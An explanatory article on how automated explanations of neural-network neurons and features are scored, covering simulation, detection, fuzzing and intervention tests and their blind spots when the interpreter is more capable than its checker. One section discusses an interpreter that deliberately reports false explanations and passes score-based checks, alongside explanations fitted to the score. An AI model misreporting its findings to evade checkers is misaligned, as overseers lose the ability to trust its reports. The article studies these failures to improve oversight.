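# Checking interpretations produced by an interpreter more capable than its checkers

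## What is being checked, and by whom

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a neural network turns inputs into outputs. A neural network is made of many simple arithmetic units, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit influences the next. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody knows in advance what a given unit is for. In the field's early years, researchers worked this out by hand. They gathered the inputs that a unit responded to most strongly, guessed what these had in common and wrote the guess down.

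Explaining units by hand does not scale to large language models, which have millions of them. Just reading a million explanations, at one a minute for forty hours a week, would take a person about eight years. In 2023 OpenAI tried giving the work to a language model. AI systems now write most such explanations, which are graded by other AI systems or with simple statistics. People look at a sample or at the average grade.

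The *subject network* is the network being explained. The *interpreter* is the AI system that writes the explanation (many papers call it the explainer). A *scorer* is a model that applies the explanation to test examples so that the explanation can be scored. The *checker* decides whether to accept the explanation, and may be a person, a weaker model or a formal procedure. One system can hold two of these roles. If a laboratory accepts, without further review, every explanation that scores above a fixed threshold, the scorer and the threshold together are the checker.

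A *capability gap* is a difference in ability between interpreter and checker. A more capable checker can redo part of the interpreter's work and compare the results, but a less capable one needs some other basis for accepting or rejecting an interpretation. Other fields already face this problem. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises a book extract in which the physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce, probably soon, solutions that physicists cannot understand. The extract also describes how Been Kim of Google DeepMind tries to teach people what a network has learned. She had chess grandmasters study concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, by solving board puzzles with no verbal explanation. They got better at the puzzles, but it was hard to tell how completely they had understood the ideas.

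### Neurons, features and a toy network

A *neuron* is a single hidden unit of the network itself, and its *activation* is the number it takes on a given input. For example, a network with only two neurons might receive short texts about ships, cooking or law. A ship text produces the activations (2, 0), a cooking text (−1, 1.7) and a law text (−1, −1.7). The second neuron is easy to describe because it is positive on cooking and negative on law. The first is positive on ships but takes the same value, −1, on cooking and law, two unrelated topics. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. They call each sign of a neuron's activation a *pole*, so the first neuron's positive pole corresponds to one topic and its negative pole to two.

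The confusion disappears when the neurons are read together. Plotted on a plane, the three pairs of numbers are arrows 120 degrees apart, one for each subject. A *feature* is a direction of this kind in the space of activations, treated as one unit of meaning. The toy network has three features but only two neurons, so the features have to share neurons, which is called superposition.

In a real network, nobody knows the directions beforehand. The usual tool for finding them is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. The toy case needs three units. Each unit measures how far the activations point along its direction and sets any negative result to zero. The ship text gives 2 on the ship unit and 0 on the others, and multiplying the ship direction by 2 recovers the original (2, 0). Training rewards accurate reconstruction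 and penalises using many units at once.

An *explanation* is a statement in words of what a neuron, feature, activation or whole network does, such as "active on texts about ships". An explanation of a sparse-autoencoder feature describes a second network's approximation of the subject network, and that approximation can be inaccurate.

### Four kinds of claim

Some explanations contain much stronger claims than others. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Nick Cammarata mentions a language-model neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. A statement about which texts activate the neuron is a **firing claim**. This is the easiest kind of claim to test, because anyone can run more texts through the network and see whether the prediction holds. But the tests support the claim only for the texts that were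 tried. Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that the weights and architecture together fix a network's behaviour on every possible input, which a sample of texts cannot do.

A **causal claim** is about what a unit does to the output, such as "This neuron makes the network more likely to write 'boat' next." Watching the neuron fire cannot establish this. Someone has to change its activation, run the network again and compare the results.

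A **circuit claim** describes how several units together compute something. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* defines circuits as structures that combine features into algorithms. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, and the example became a standard illustration of superposition. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination. The observation about the dog neurons could be accurate even if the explanation of what the network was doing with them is wrong.

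The most demanding kind is a **goal claim**, which states what the whole network is trying to achieve. A network that aims at correct answers and one that aims at pleasing its user will behave alike whenever the user already believes the correct answer. A goal claim is useful only if it also holds in situations that nobody has tested. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a related point, that one of the field's founding motives was to anticipate new behaviour outside the training data. A goal claim made by a system more capable than people would be much harder for them to confirm than the other three kinds, and they might never be able to.

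Getting the lower-level claims in this list right does not settle the higher-level ones. Correct claims about when every neuron fires would not establish what the neurons cause or how they combine, and people with a complete wiring diagram might still disagree about the goal.

### Three ways of being wrong

An explanation can be false because of an *honest mistake*, when the interpreter did its best but its evidence or tools misled it. For example, Cammarata's Titanic neuron seemed to have some unrelated functions, but many of these turned out to be cases where the word "boat" was about to appear. The analysis tool missed the connection because it analyzed only the text before each point. Better tools and more examples tend to catch mistakes like this. So does a second interpreter that works independently, since it has no particular reason to make the same mistake.

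An explanation can also be *fitted to the score*. Suppose the test for the toy network's first neuron contains ship texts and cooking texts but no law texts. The description "negative on cooking" gets a full score even though it is incomplete. An interpreter that arrived at it by chance has simply made a mistake. But if developers trained the interpreter on this score, or had it write fifty descriptions and kept the top scorer, the description is a result of the gap in the test, and the same process will produce thousands more with the same fault. A second interpreter trained on the same score will probably agree with the first, so their agreement is poor evidence that the description is right. A new test that includes law texts reveals the problem immediately.

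The third case is a *deliberate falsehood*, in which the interpreter has information that points to one explanation but reports a different one. A falsehood counts as deliberate here if the interpreter's reports differ systematically from what it has worked out, even without anything like human malice. More data does not help if the interpreter chooses or summarises it, and a new test helps only if the interpreter could not foresee it. The checker needs evidence that does not pass through the interpreter, or questions whose answers the checker can verify itself.

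All three can produce the same sentence with the same score, so the score does not show which one occurred. A safeguard that works well against one may do nothing about another.

### Are neurons already legible?

If Cammarata's essay is right, it changes what there is to explain. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that networks combine unrelated concepts, which must be separated before study can begin. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and started OpenAI's 2023 project, held that belief for years but now thinks it rested on misread evidence. The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. He now thinks it was responding to a V shape common to both.

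From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though these often respond to a few closely related things as well. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, OpenAI's project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and the median neuron in an Anthropic study of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on the rubric. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the increase can't be attributed to either alone. His result on InceptionV1 is better controlled. He finds that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easily interpretable when the model size and training data stay the same but the architecture has ordinary improvements, whereas earlier work had found almost none.

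How many jobs a neuron has is partly a matter of judgement. One neuron Cammarata describes began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to cover "diy" and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He counts this as orderly growth, but a stricter grader might count three jobs. He acknowledges that the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one regards as a single thing, and he warns against optimising the number or relying on it too heavily.

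Others in the field were less enthusiastic. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects three responses. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that under 0.01% of a top model's workings are understood, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, although his *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) had described the field's success stories as multiplying fast. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and six colleagues, had already described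 his team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward problems where progress can be measured directly.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be about right. Cammarata's figure is the share of units to which someone can assign a main job, which mostly involves firing claims. Understanding how a model works also requires circuit claims, and there are vastly more combinations of neurons than neurons. Cammarata has conceded that how much the combinations matter is an open question, and that his news is not a full solution.

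Goodfire followed the essay in November with a technical paper, which includes automated neuron descriptions that predict when neurons fire. The paper also reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B can run on only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts it selects for each token (a word or piece of a word), with a 2.9% rise in prediction error. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, holding the error to the same rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. So even if each neuron is legible, a checker has to get through a longer account of a single prediction as models grow.

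### Reading the weights directly

A month after the essay, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that an interpreter can sometimes work without activations. They pasted the raw weights of small game-playing networks into a prompt and asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which game each network had learned. Astra, which had no tools and could not run the networks, named all four games correctly. It stated 99% confidence in its answer for the Breakout network, which has 17,253 weights.

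Honnibal (2026) tabulated the experiments in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* and found that Astra read raw weights in only three of them, on very small networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. The result that drew most attention was a repair to the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is more than four thousand times larger than the biggest of these networks. For that repair, Astra wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems.

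That repair is a good example of a causal claim that comes with a test. Astra traced the model's endless repetition to one direction in the output of two layers, and subtracted that direction from 0.016% of the weights. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that the share of answers to a mathematics test that ran into the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. People could also retrace the work. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is a special case of activation steering, an established technique that pushes activations along a fixed direction. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) made the same repair with two short runs of a standard optimisation method, and changed an eighth as many weights.

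The game-reading also looks less mysterious once the details are known. The network's inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of code to turn the first layer into a picture from which a person could guess most of the games. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, ran a model on a laptop that correctly identified three of the four games, though he found its written reasoning "almost incomprehensible". The researchers didn't need the reasoning to check the answers, because they had trained the networks and knew which games were correct. A checker who didn't know the answers would have had only the reasoning to judge by.

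In a companion experiment, Astra correctly named the shapes that three image-generating networks produce, but Maier notes that it drew outlines where the networks draw filled shapes. It did well on one circuit claim. Working with code on three small language models, it identified the copying heads (components that repeat earlier text), and its list exactly matched the measured ones. It used a method that human researchers had already published.

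The experiment closest to testing a claim about a model's goals had the worst results. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra pairs of small language models and asked which model in each pair tended to be sycophantic. Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. When it could also choose texts and see which words the models attended to in them, it was right for all three pairs tested, which would happen one time in eight by guessing.

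## Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The researchers who tested Astra on game-playing networks knew the right answers in advance. No one has such answers for the neurons of an ordinary language model, but anyone who has the model can run it on a text and record when a neuron fires. In most scoring methods, a scorer that has not seen the neuron's activations reads an explanation of the neuron and predicts when it will fire on some texts. The score is higher when the predictions match the record more closely.

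The research group EleutherAI treats an explanation as a classifier that sorts texts by whether they activate a feature. Its example is a feature that activates on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". An interpreter might explain this feature too broadly as "the word 'stop'", which also fits bus stops and stop signs, or too narrowly as "'stop' after 'don't'", which leaves out "won't stop".

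Two standard measures, recall and precision, distinguish these faults. *Recall* is the share of the feature's real activations that fit the explanation. *Precision* is the share of cases fitting the explanation in which the feature is active. The explanation "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall but poor precision, and "'stop' after 'don't'" has perfect precision but poor recall.

The problem of overly broad explanations appeared as soon as language models began writing them. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) credits Leo Gao with first noticing the problem and with discovering a "don't stop" neuron.

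### Simulation

OpenAI's project, published in May 2023, introduced simulation scoring. GPT-4 explained the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and then also scored the explanations. Bau Lab's notes on the method, *Automated Interpretability*, give the numbers in the first step.

1. The researchers ran GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and kept the 20 that activated a given neuron most strongly.
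2. GPT-4 read examples of this kind, with the activation listed beside each token, and wrote a short explanation.
3. GPT-4 then received the explanation and some texts without the activations, and predicted the activation on every token.
4. A program computed the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If $s_i$ is the prediction for token $i$, $a_i$ is the real activation, and a bar marks an average over all tokens, the simulation score is

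$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(a_i-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. It depends only on the pattern, so doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged.

For example, suppose each word in the text "Don't stop now because the next stop is really near" is one token. The feature has an activation of 10 on the first "stop" and 0 on the other nine words. A scorer given the explanation "the word 'stop'" predicts 10 for both occurrences and 0 for the other words. The average activation is 1 and the average prediction is 2. The numerator is 80 and the denominator is √160 × √90 = 120, so r = 0.67. The explanation gets two thirds of the maximum score even though half of the scorer's positive predictions were wrong.

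The narrow explanation can lower r just as much. If a ten-word text contains "don't stop" once and "won't stop" once, the scorer predicts only one of the two activations and r is again 0.67. In a long text where the feature is either on or off, and mostly off, r is close to the square root of precision times recall, so the formula itself penalises low precision and low recall equally.

In practice, though, EleutherAI considers simulation biased towards recall. The bias comes from the choice of texts. Neurons fire rarely, so on a random text the real activations are usually all zero and the correlation is undefined. Researchers therefore compute simulation scores mainly on texts in which the neuron fires. A text chosen because it contains "don't stop" will seldom also mention a bus stop, so on most such texts the broad explanation scores 1.00, while the narrow one still fails on every "won't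 stop".

The first results were modest. Just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, according to OpenAI's summary of the project, which has the same title as the paper. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by contractors. Scores went up with a more capable interpreter, and when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident.

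Bau Lab mentions that an explanation might predict the activations well but in a way that only a language model can decode. OpenAI's researchers checked for this by asking people which explanations they preferred, and people preferred the ones with high scores. This check works only if people can judge the explanations themselves, which was easy enough for neurons in GPT-2.

Researchers still use simulation. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the model Gemma4-12b predicts on a scale from 0 to 10 how strongly a unit in a vision model will respond to patches of an image. Gemma4-12b reads only captions of the patches, so a poor caption can lower the score of a good explanation.

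### Detection

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. In July 2024 EleutherAI proposed two tests that need less, detection and fuzzing. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) then tried them on much larger sparse autoencoders in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

In detection, the scorer judges whole texts rather than individual tokens. It reads the explanation and five short texts at a time, in random order, and marks each text 1 if it expects the feature to fire anywhere in it and 0 if not. EleutherAI's version uses 50 texts that activate the feature, five from each tenth of the range between the feature's weakest and strongest activations, and 20 random texts that do not activate it.

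A scorer that always answered 1 would get 50 of these 70 texts right, or 71%, without reading any of them. EleutherAI therefore reports *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of two shares:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating texts accepted}}{\text{all activating texts}} + \frac{\text{other texts rejected}}{\text{all other texts}}\right)$$

Always answering 1 now gives 0.5, which is also what guessing gives on average.

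Suppose a detection test for the "stop" feature has ten texts that activate it, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and ten negatives, which don't activate it. A scorer that follows the explanation "the word 'stop'" accepts all ten activating texts. If none of the negatives contains "stop", the scorer rejects them all, and the explanation scores 1.00. If six of the negatives mention bus stops or stop signs, the scorer wrongly accepts those six, and the score drops to 0.70. The table compares these scores with those of the narrow explanation and the correct one.

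| Explanation | No negative contains "stop" | Six negatives contain "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the easy negatives, the test cannot distinguish the broad explanation from the correct one, and it ranks the broad explanation above the narrow one. With the harder negatives, it ranks the narrow explanation above the broad one. The feature and the explanations are the same in both columns.

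### Fuzzing

An explanation can pass detection without identifying the right word. The explanation "someone refuses to give up" might separate texts with "don't stop" and "won't stop" from random texts fairly well, even though the feature activates only on "stop". Fuzzing tests for this by marking some of the words in each text and having the scorer decide whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

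All 70 texts in EleutherAI's fuzzing test activate the feature. In 50 of them, the marks are on the words that activate it, and in the other 20 they are on randomly chosen words that do not. In "we won't stop", for example, a mark on "stop" is correct and a mark on "we" is wrong. The interpretation "someone refuses to give up" scores badly because it gives the scorer little reason to prefer one word to the other. But the interpretation "the word 'stop'" again gets a perfect score, because every correct mark is on "stop" and a random mark almost never is.

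The scorer was a weak point. When EleutherAI's researchers looked at individual features by hand, they found that the scorer, Llama 3 70B, did reasonably well on correctly marked texts but failed to recognise the wrongly marked ones. They suspected the task was too hard for it. Paulo and colleagues found that a smaller scorer gives lower scores, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B.

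If the interpreter is more capable than the scorer, it may produce a correct explanation that is too subtle for the scorer to apply. That explanation will get a low score, and a cruder one may score higher. A pipeline that keeps only the top-scoring explanations will then tend to keep those the scorer can apply.

Paulo and colleagues give examples of explanations that score well on one test and poorly on another. One explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scorer could recognise a marked "is" as the right kind of word. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs occur in nearly every text and the explanation does not specify which ones activate the feature. Another explanation, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. It was easy to tell a marked link from marked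 ordinary text, but much harder to predict which part of a link would activate the feature.

### Cost and agreement with people

Detection and fuzzing need only one digit per text from the scorer. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring a feature on 100 texts takes 240 output tokens by detection and about 46,700 by token-by-token simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, scoring 100,000 features would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $18,700 by simulation. A cheaper form of simulation, at $3,600, reads all the predictions at once, but it needs the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens in its prompt, which companies that sell access to closed models do not provide.

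Detection and fuzzing measure something somewhat different from simulation. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores. Paulo and colleagues compared the rankings of 800 explanations and found a correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. This makes sense, since fuzzing and simulation both test explanations on particular tokens, while detection tests them on whole texts.

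Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted texts, on a four-point scale. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. So fuzzing and detection follow human judgement about as well as simulation, which takes more compute. But the people rated one text at a time, and someone who sees "don't stop" next to the explanation "the word 'stop'" has no particular reason to give the explanation a low rating. Agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a test catches explanations that are too broad.

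The gap between human and machine interpreters had mostly closed by then. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, explanations by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as a person's. But in EleutherAI's version, only one researcher wrote the human explanations, and for just 35 features, while each model explained 350. The group also notes that people do not always write with detection and fuzzing scores in mind.

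### Choosing the texts

If the word "stop" makes up one token in 5,000, a random negative of 32 tokens, the length that Paulo and colleagues used, has about a 0.6% chance of containing it. A set of 100 random negatives would on average include fewer than one such text, so the score of the broad explanation would hardly change. Paulo and colleagues say that random negatives cannot show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a certain context. They expect the problem to get worse as sparse autoencoders grow and their features become more specific.

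Random negatives are still common. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, describes each feature from up to five of its strongest examples, then tests the description on further activating examples and random negatives. The result is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum). In the detection test above, the explanation "the word 'stop'" has an F1 of 1.00 with the easy negatives and 0.77 with the harder ones. Including precision helps only if the test contains texts on which the explanation could be wrong.

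Tests also contain a much higher share of activating texts than ordinary writing does. Most features Paulo and colleagues studied are active in less than 0.1% of their data. Suppose a feature is active in one text in a thousand, and a scorer using its explanation correctly classifies 95% of the activating texts and 95% of the others. Among 100,000 ordinary texts, the scorer would find 95 of the 100 that activate the feature, but it would also flag 4,995 that do not, so fewer than 2% of the flagged texts would be real cases. The balanced accuracy of 0.95 would therefore mislead someone who wants to use the explanation to search a large body of text.

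One remedy is to use negatives that resemble the activating texts. EleutherAI suggests taking them from texts that activate a similar feature, one whose direction in activation space is close to that of the feature under test. A feature for "stop" in road signs would be a good source for the example here. Similar features are sometimes active on the same text, so each candidate needs checking to confirm that the feature under test is inactive. EleutherAI also suggests replacing an activating word with a synonym that leaves the feature inactive. According to Paulo and colleagues, earlier work showed that a significant fraction of explanations fail to distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

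A model can also write new texts from the explanation, which are then scored by how many of them activate the feature. EleutherAI calls this generation scoring. A model given only "the word 'stop'" will write some sentences about bus stops, which don't activate the feature, so a broad explanation scores lower without anyone having to choose negatives. When EleutherAI asked for ten texts per explanation, a significant fraction of the explanations produced texts that did not activate the feature, though this may have been partly due to the model that wrote them. The test has the opposite weakness to detection, because an explanation that is too narrow, such as "'stop' after 'don't'", would get a perfect score.

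The choice of activating texts affects both the explanation and the test. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest examples are about buffers that separate or protect things. An interpreter that saw only those examples explained the feature that way, and its explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. An interpreter that saw examples from the whole range of activations added buffs and the television character Buffy, and its explanation scored 0.95 and 0.93. A test that used only the strongest examples would not have shown this gap.

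Showing the interpreter more varied examples can also make its explanations worse. For a feature about food, the varied examples led to a vague explanation about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. When the interpreter saw only the strongest examples, its explanation was about food and leftovers and scored 0.89 on both.

In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness in simulation scores. They took existing descriptions of 1,000 neurons from one layer of the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured each neuron's purity, which is high if strong activations occur only in texts that fit the description. Many descriptions with high simulation scores had low purity, so the neurons also responded strongly to texts that didn't fit. Average purity was lower in the top tenth by simulation score than in the whole sample.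 Puri and colleagues suspect this happened because training had fitted the interpreter to simulation scores, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Goodfire's tests of neuron descriptions

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical paper that accompanied Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a description of each. A judge model then acted as the scorer, testing the descriptions by detection, mode classification, simulation and input synthesis.

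In the detection test, the judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy when the non-firing passages were random text. That is a strong result for neurons, but random text is easy to rule out, so the result is little evidence that the descriptions could separate firing passages from similar ones where the neuron doesn't fire.

Mode classification deals with neurons that have more than one role, which the paper calls modes. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one that far outweighs the others in its causal effects. The rest have a small number of modes. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. A description mentioning only Colorado could do very well on detection because few of the sampled activating texts would involve tornadoes. Testing the modes separately is a sensible way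 to look for such omissions.

Tigges and colleagues measure the success of simulation differently from OpenAI. Switching a neuron off makes the language model's predictions worse, and they measured how much of this damage is undone when the judge's simulated activations replace the real ones. The simulated activations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Excluding damage that no description could undo is a useful control, because it avoids penalizing the descriptions for it. Unlike a correlation, the measure also gives more weight to errors that have more effect on the model's predictions.

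The 73% applies to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues report that they can describe a neuron's firing more precisely the stronger it is. The judge only had to predict when and how strongly a neuron fires. The rest of the network then used the simulated activation as it would have used the real one, so a judge could have scored 100% without any information about the neuron's effect on the output.

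For input synthesis, a model used the descriptions to write new texts, some of which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture part of what drives the neurons, since nobody could have found these texts by searching the corpus. Like generation scoring, though, input synthesis does not penalise a description for leaving things out, because the model needs only one strong trigger to write a text that exceeds the corpus maximum.

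### What a high score supports

An explanation's detection score of 0.95 supports the prediction that a scorer of the same ability, after reading the explanation, will correctly sort about 95% of new texts drawn in the same way, with equal numbers of activating and non-activating ones. Texts drawn differently could give a different result. This is the main point of testingthewaters' reply to Goodfire, which argues that the dataset determines how hard a network is to interpret. For example, a neuron for Colorado may look simple on one set of texts but less simple on weather reports.

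An average score is even weaker evidence about any particular unit. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a network designed to have more interpretable neurons, reports a mean classification accuracy of 0.866 over 100 neurons, 43% higher than for a comparable ordinary network. That mean is useful for comparing the two designs, but it could come from 100 fairly good explanations, or from about 73 perfect ones and 27 no better than guessing. The paper also describes a manual check of 20 neurons, each of which responded to a specific concept, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

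The score also covers only the part of the explanation that the scorer used. Suppose an interpreter writes, "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't', which the network uses to judge how determined the user is." The first half is enough to predict every activation, so the explanation scores 1.00 on detection. The second half is a claim about purpose, which the test did not check. A checker who accepts whole explanations because they score well will also accept untested additions like this one.

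*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses neuron descriptions from Transluce, a research organisation whose system writes several candidate descriptions for each neuron and keeps the one with the best simulation score. The paper treats a description as evidence of what a neuron responds to, and does not assume that a neuron with a moral-sounding description is engaged in moral reasoning. It also notes that the system's titles for groups of neurons are summaries of the descriptions, and that nobody has scored these titles against activations. A reader could easily assume that the titles are as well tested as the descriptions.

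A true explanation can also score badly. EleutherAI describes a feature in the language model Pythia that fires on an assortment of function words and punctuation marks. The interpreter found no pattern in them until it saw that the feature makes words such as "her", "she" and "herself" more likely to come next. EleutherAI gives the true explanation as "this feature promotes gendered pronouns". To use that explanation in a detection test, the scorer would have to work out from each text whether Pythia was about to favour such a pronoun. The explanation is a causal claim, so the natural test is to change the feature's activation.

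## Scoring an explanation by changing the network

Texts that activate Pythia's pronoun feature look like a jumble, but the feature's effect is easy to describe. For other units, the inputs seem easy to describe, but the description leaves out what the unit does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron makes the word "John" more likely both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description covers when it fires but does not include the word "John".

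That description comes from Transluce's database. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that its descriptions score about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. But a description can perfectly predict a neuron's firing and still omit John.

A neuron of this kind affects the rest of the network by multiplying one fixed list of numbers, its output vector, by its activation and adding the result to a running total that later layers take as input. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Two neurons could fire on the same texts but push the output in different directions.

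Looking at outputs can also make a neuron seem simpler. The "John" neuron responds to topics as unrelated as password crackers and the Gospels, so it is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output does one thing. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They read the output vectors with the J-lens, a tool that estimates a vector's effect by averaging the network's sensitivity to small changes over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, warn that some positions add a lot of noise to this average. Shone and Dunlap also tested their hypotheses directly by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

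### High scores with little effect

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang and four colleagues tested whether GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons were accurate as causal claims. They first measured how well the explanations predicted when the neurons fired. For 300 explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8, average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50.

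They then tested for effects by copying activations from one run of the network into another. For example, GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers would record the activations of some neurons on "The year after 2000 is" and insert them while the network processed the 2023 sentence. If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. Other tasks involved converting units, changing verb tense and recalling capital cities.

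For each task, the researchers altered a growing share of neurons, starting with those that GPT-4 had most confidently linked to the relevant concept. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as neurons picked at random. Neurons linked to numbers did better than random ones, but still much worse than a third group, which they chose by measuring which neurons fired on the right words and not on others. So neurons with the right effects existed, but the explanations were a poor guide to them.

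This result is weaker than it may seem. GPT-4 had seen only activations, so its explanations were only claims about when neurons fire. A failed task is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because the neurons might matter for some task that nobody tried. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron produced the expected change in behaviour, so part of the problem may have been the choice of single neurons as the unit to explain.

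Later work has had more success with small groups of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a model's output back to the neurons that contributed to it, and finds that about 100 neurons can be enough to control a behaviour. This is good evidence that neurons are usable units for causal claims, but it doesn't support the 2023 explanations, because the method picks neurons by estimated effect and doesn't use descriptions.

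### Intervention scoring

Paulo and Belrose (2025) call the usual predictive scoring "entirely correlational" in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. Paulo and colleagues introduced intervention scoring alongside larger tests of detection and fuzzing. It measures how well an explanation accounts for what happens when someone alters the feature.

1. The researchers take 40 passages in which the feature fires, ranging from weak to strong activations, and cut each one off at the first token where it fires. They set aside ten passages for the interpreter and 30 for scoring.
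2. On the interpreter's ten passages, they strengthen the feature at the last token and list the tokens whose probability rises most. The interpreter reads these lists and writes a short explanation, such as "numbers".
3. The subject network continues each of the other 30 passages twice, for up to eight tokens. One continuation is normal. For the other, the researchers add an extra amount of the feature at every step.
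4. The scorer reads a continuation, followed by the unfinished sentence "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". The researchers record how probable the scorer finds the explanation as the ending.
5. They compare this probability after the altered and the normal continuation, and average the difference over all the passages.

If $x$ is a passage, $z$ the explanation, $g$ a normal continuation, $i$ an altered one and $p$ the scorer's probability, the intervention score is

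$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\log p(z\mid i)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{g}\,\log p(z\mid g)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Suppose the scorer gives the ending "reputation" a probability of 0.005 after a normal continuation and 0.02 after an altered one. The explanation has become four times as likely, which contributes log 4, or about 1.39. An explanation that fits the altered text no better than the normal text scores 0. The subtraction matters because some phrases are likely endings for almost any passage, and those gain nothing from the change.

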